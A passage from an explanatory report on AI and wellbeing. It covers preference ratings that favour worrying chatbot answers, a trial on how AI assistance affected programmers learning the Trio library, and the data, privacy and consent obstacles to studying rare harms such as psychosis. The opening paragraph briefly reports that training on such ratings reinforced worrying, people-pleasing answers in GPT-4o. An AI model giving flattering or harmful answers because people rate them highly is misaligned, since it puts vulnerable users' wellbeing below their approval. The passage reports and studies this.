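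A lab that trains a model on such ratings could reinforce the problem, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the systems Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged the worrying answers. That is better than the raw ratings, but a lab would want the system to discourage those answers.

Worrying conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. This may reflect a change in who gives ratings. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, people have less reason to rate technical answers, and personal conversations become a larger share of the sample.

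### Learning a new skill

Relying on AI may also stop people from learning to do the work themselves. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

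The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance. The scores differed most on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the group without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone.

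Scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used it.

| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
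| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Asking for explanations may protect learning, but the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or better at learning. The groups are also very small. A follow-up trial could test this by assigning some people to ask for explanations and others to have the AI write everything.

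A quiz taken minutes after the task can't measure what people will remember in six months, or whether they would catch up with more practice. Users may learn even less from newer coding agents, which can do the whole job without careful questions from the user. Comparison groups are also getting harder to find. In the first pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second, despite stricter warnings.

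### What independent researchers would need

Short trials can detect small changes in common feelings such as loneliness, but not rare, severe harms such as psychosis. Suppose three in 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode in a year without using a chatbot, and four in 10,000 do when using one. Among 800 million users, that difference would mean 80,000 extra cases a year. There would probably be no cases in either group of a year-long trial of 1,000 people. Researchers would need over 500,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

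Company logs cover enough people, but they lack a comparison group and don't record what happens after a user closes the chat. Because many people use models from more than one company, outside researchers would need usage data from several companies, including how much each person used a model and which version.

They would also need to follow people for longer, which is difficult because many participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower wellbeing, based on two surveys of Character.AI users about a year apart. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully replace the missing answers if the people who were doing worst were the most likely to drop out.

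Health records would help with both problems, because hospitals record serious illness even when a patient stops answering surveys. Linking these records to chat logs could show whether heavy use came before or after the first recorded symptoms. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chats. Even then, early symptoms that no doctor has recorded could lead someone to use a chatbot heavily, so researchers would still need to compare heavy users with similar people who used it less.

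Linking the records would seriously threaten privacy, because a file that combines someone's psychiatric history with their chatbot conversations would be extremely damaging if it leaked. A trusted body could do the linking and let researchers see only statistics, but a rule like Clio's, which drops small groups, could have hidden all 28 of the Vanderbilt patients.

Asking for consent protects people but changes who takes part, since those who agree may be less vulnerable than those who refuse. The Vanderbilt researchers had permission to use existing records without asking each patient, but doing the same with private chats would be much harder to justify. A lab could get a good comparison group by giving a new model to randomly chosen users first, but Phang and colleagues believe people should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and agree to take part.

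Consent is hardest to arrange for children. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 American middle schoolers and found that over half were using chatbots, for reasons he said they wouldn't share with their parents or teachers (SmarterArticles, *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly*, 2026). A study that required a parent's permission to read the chats would probably miss many of those children.
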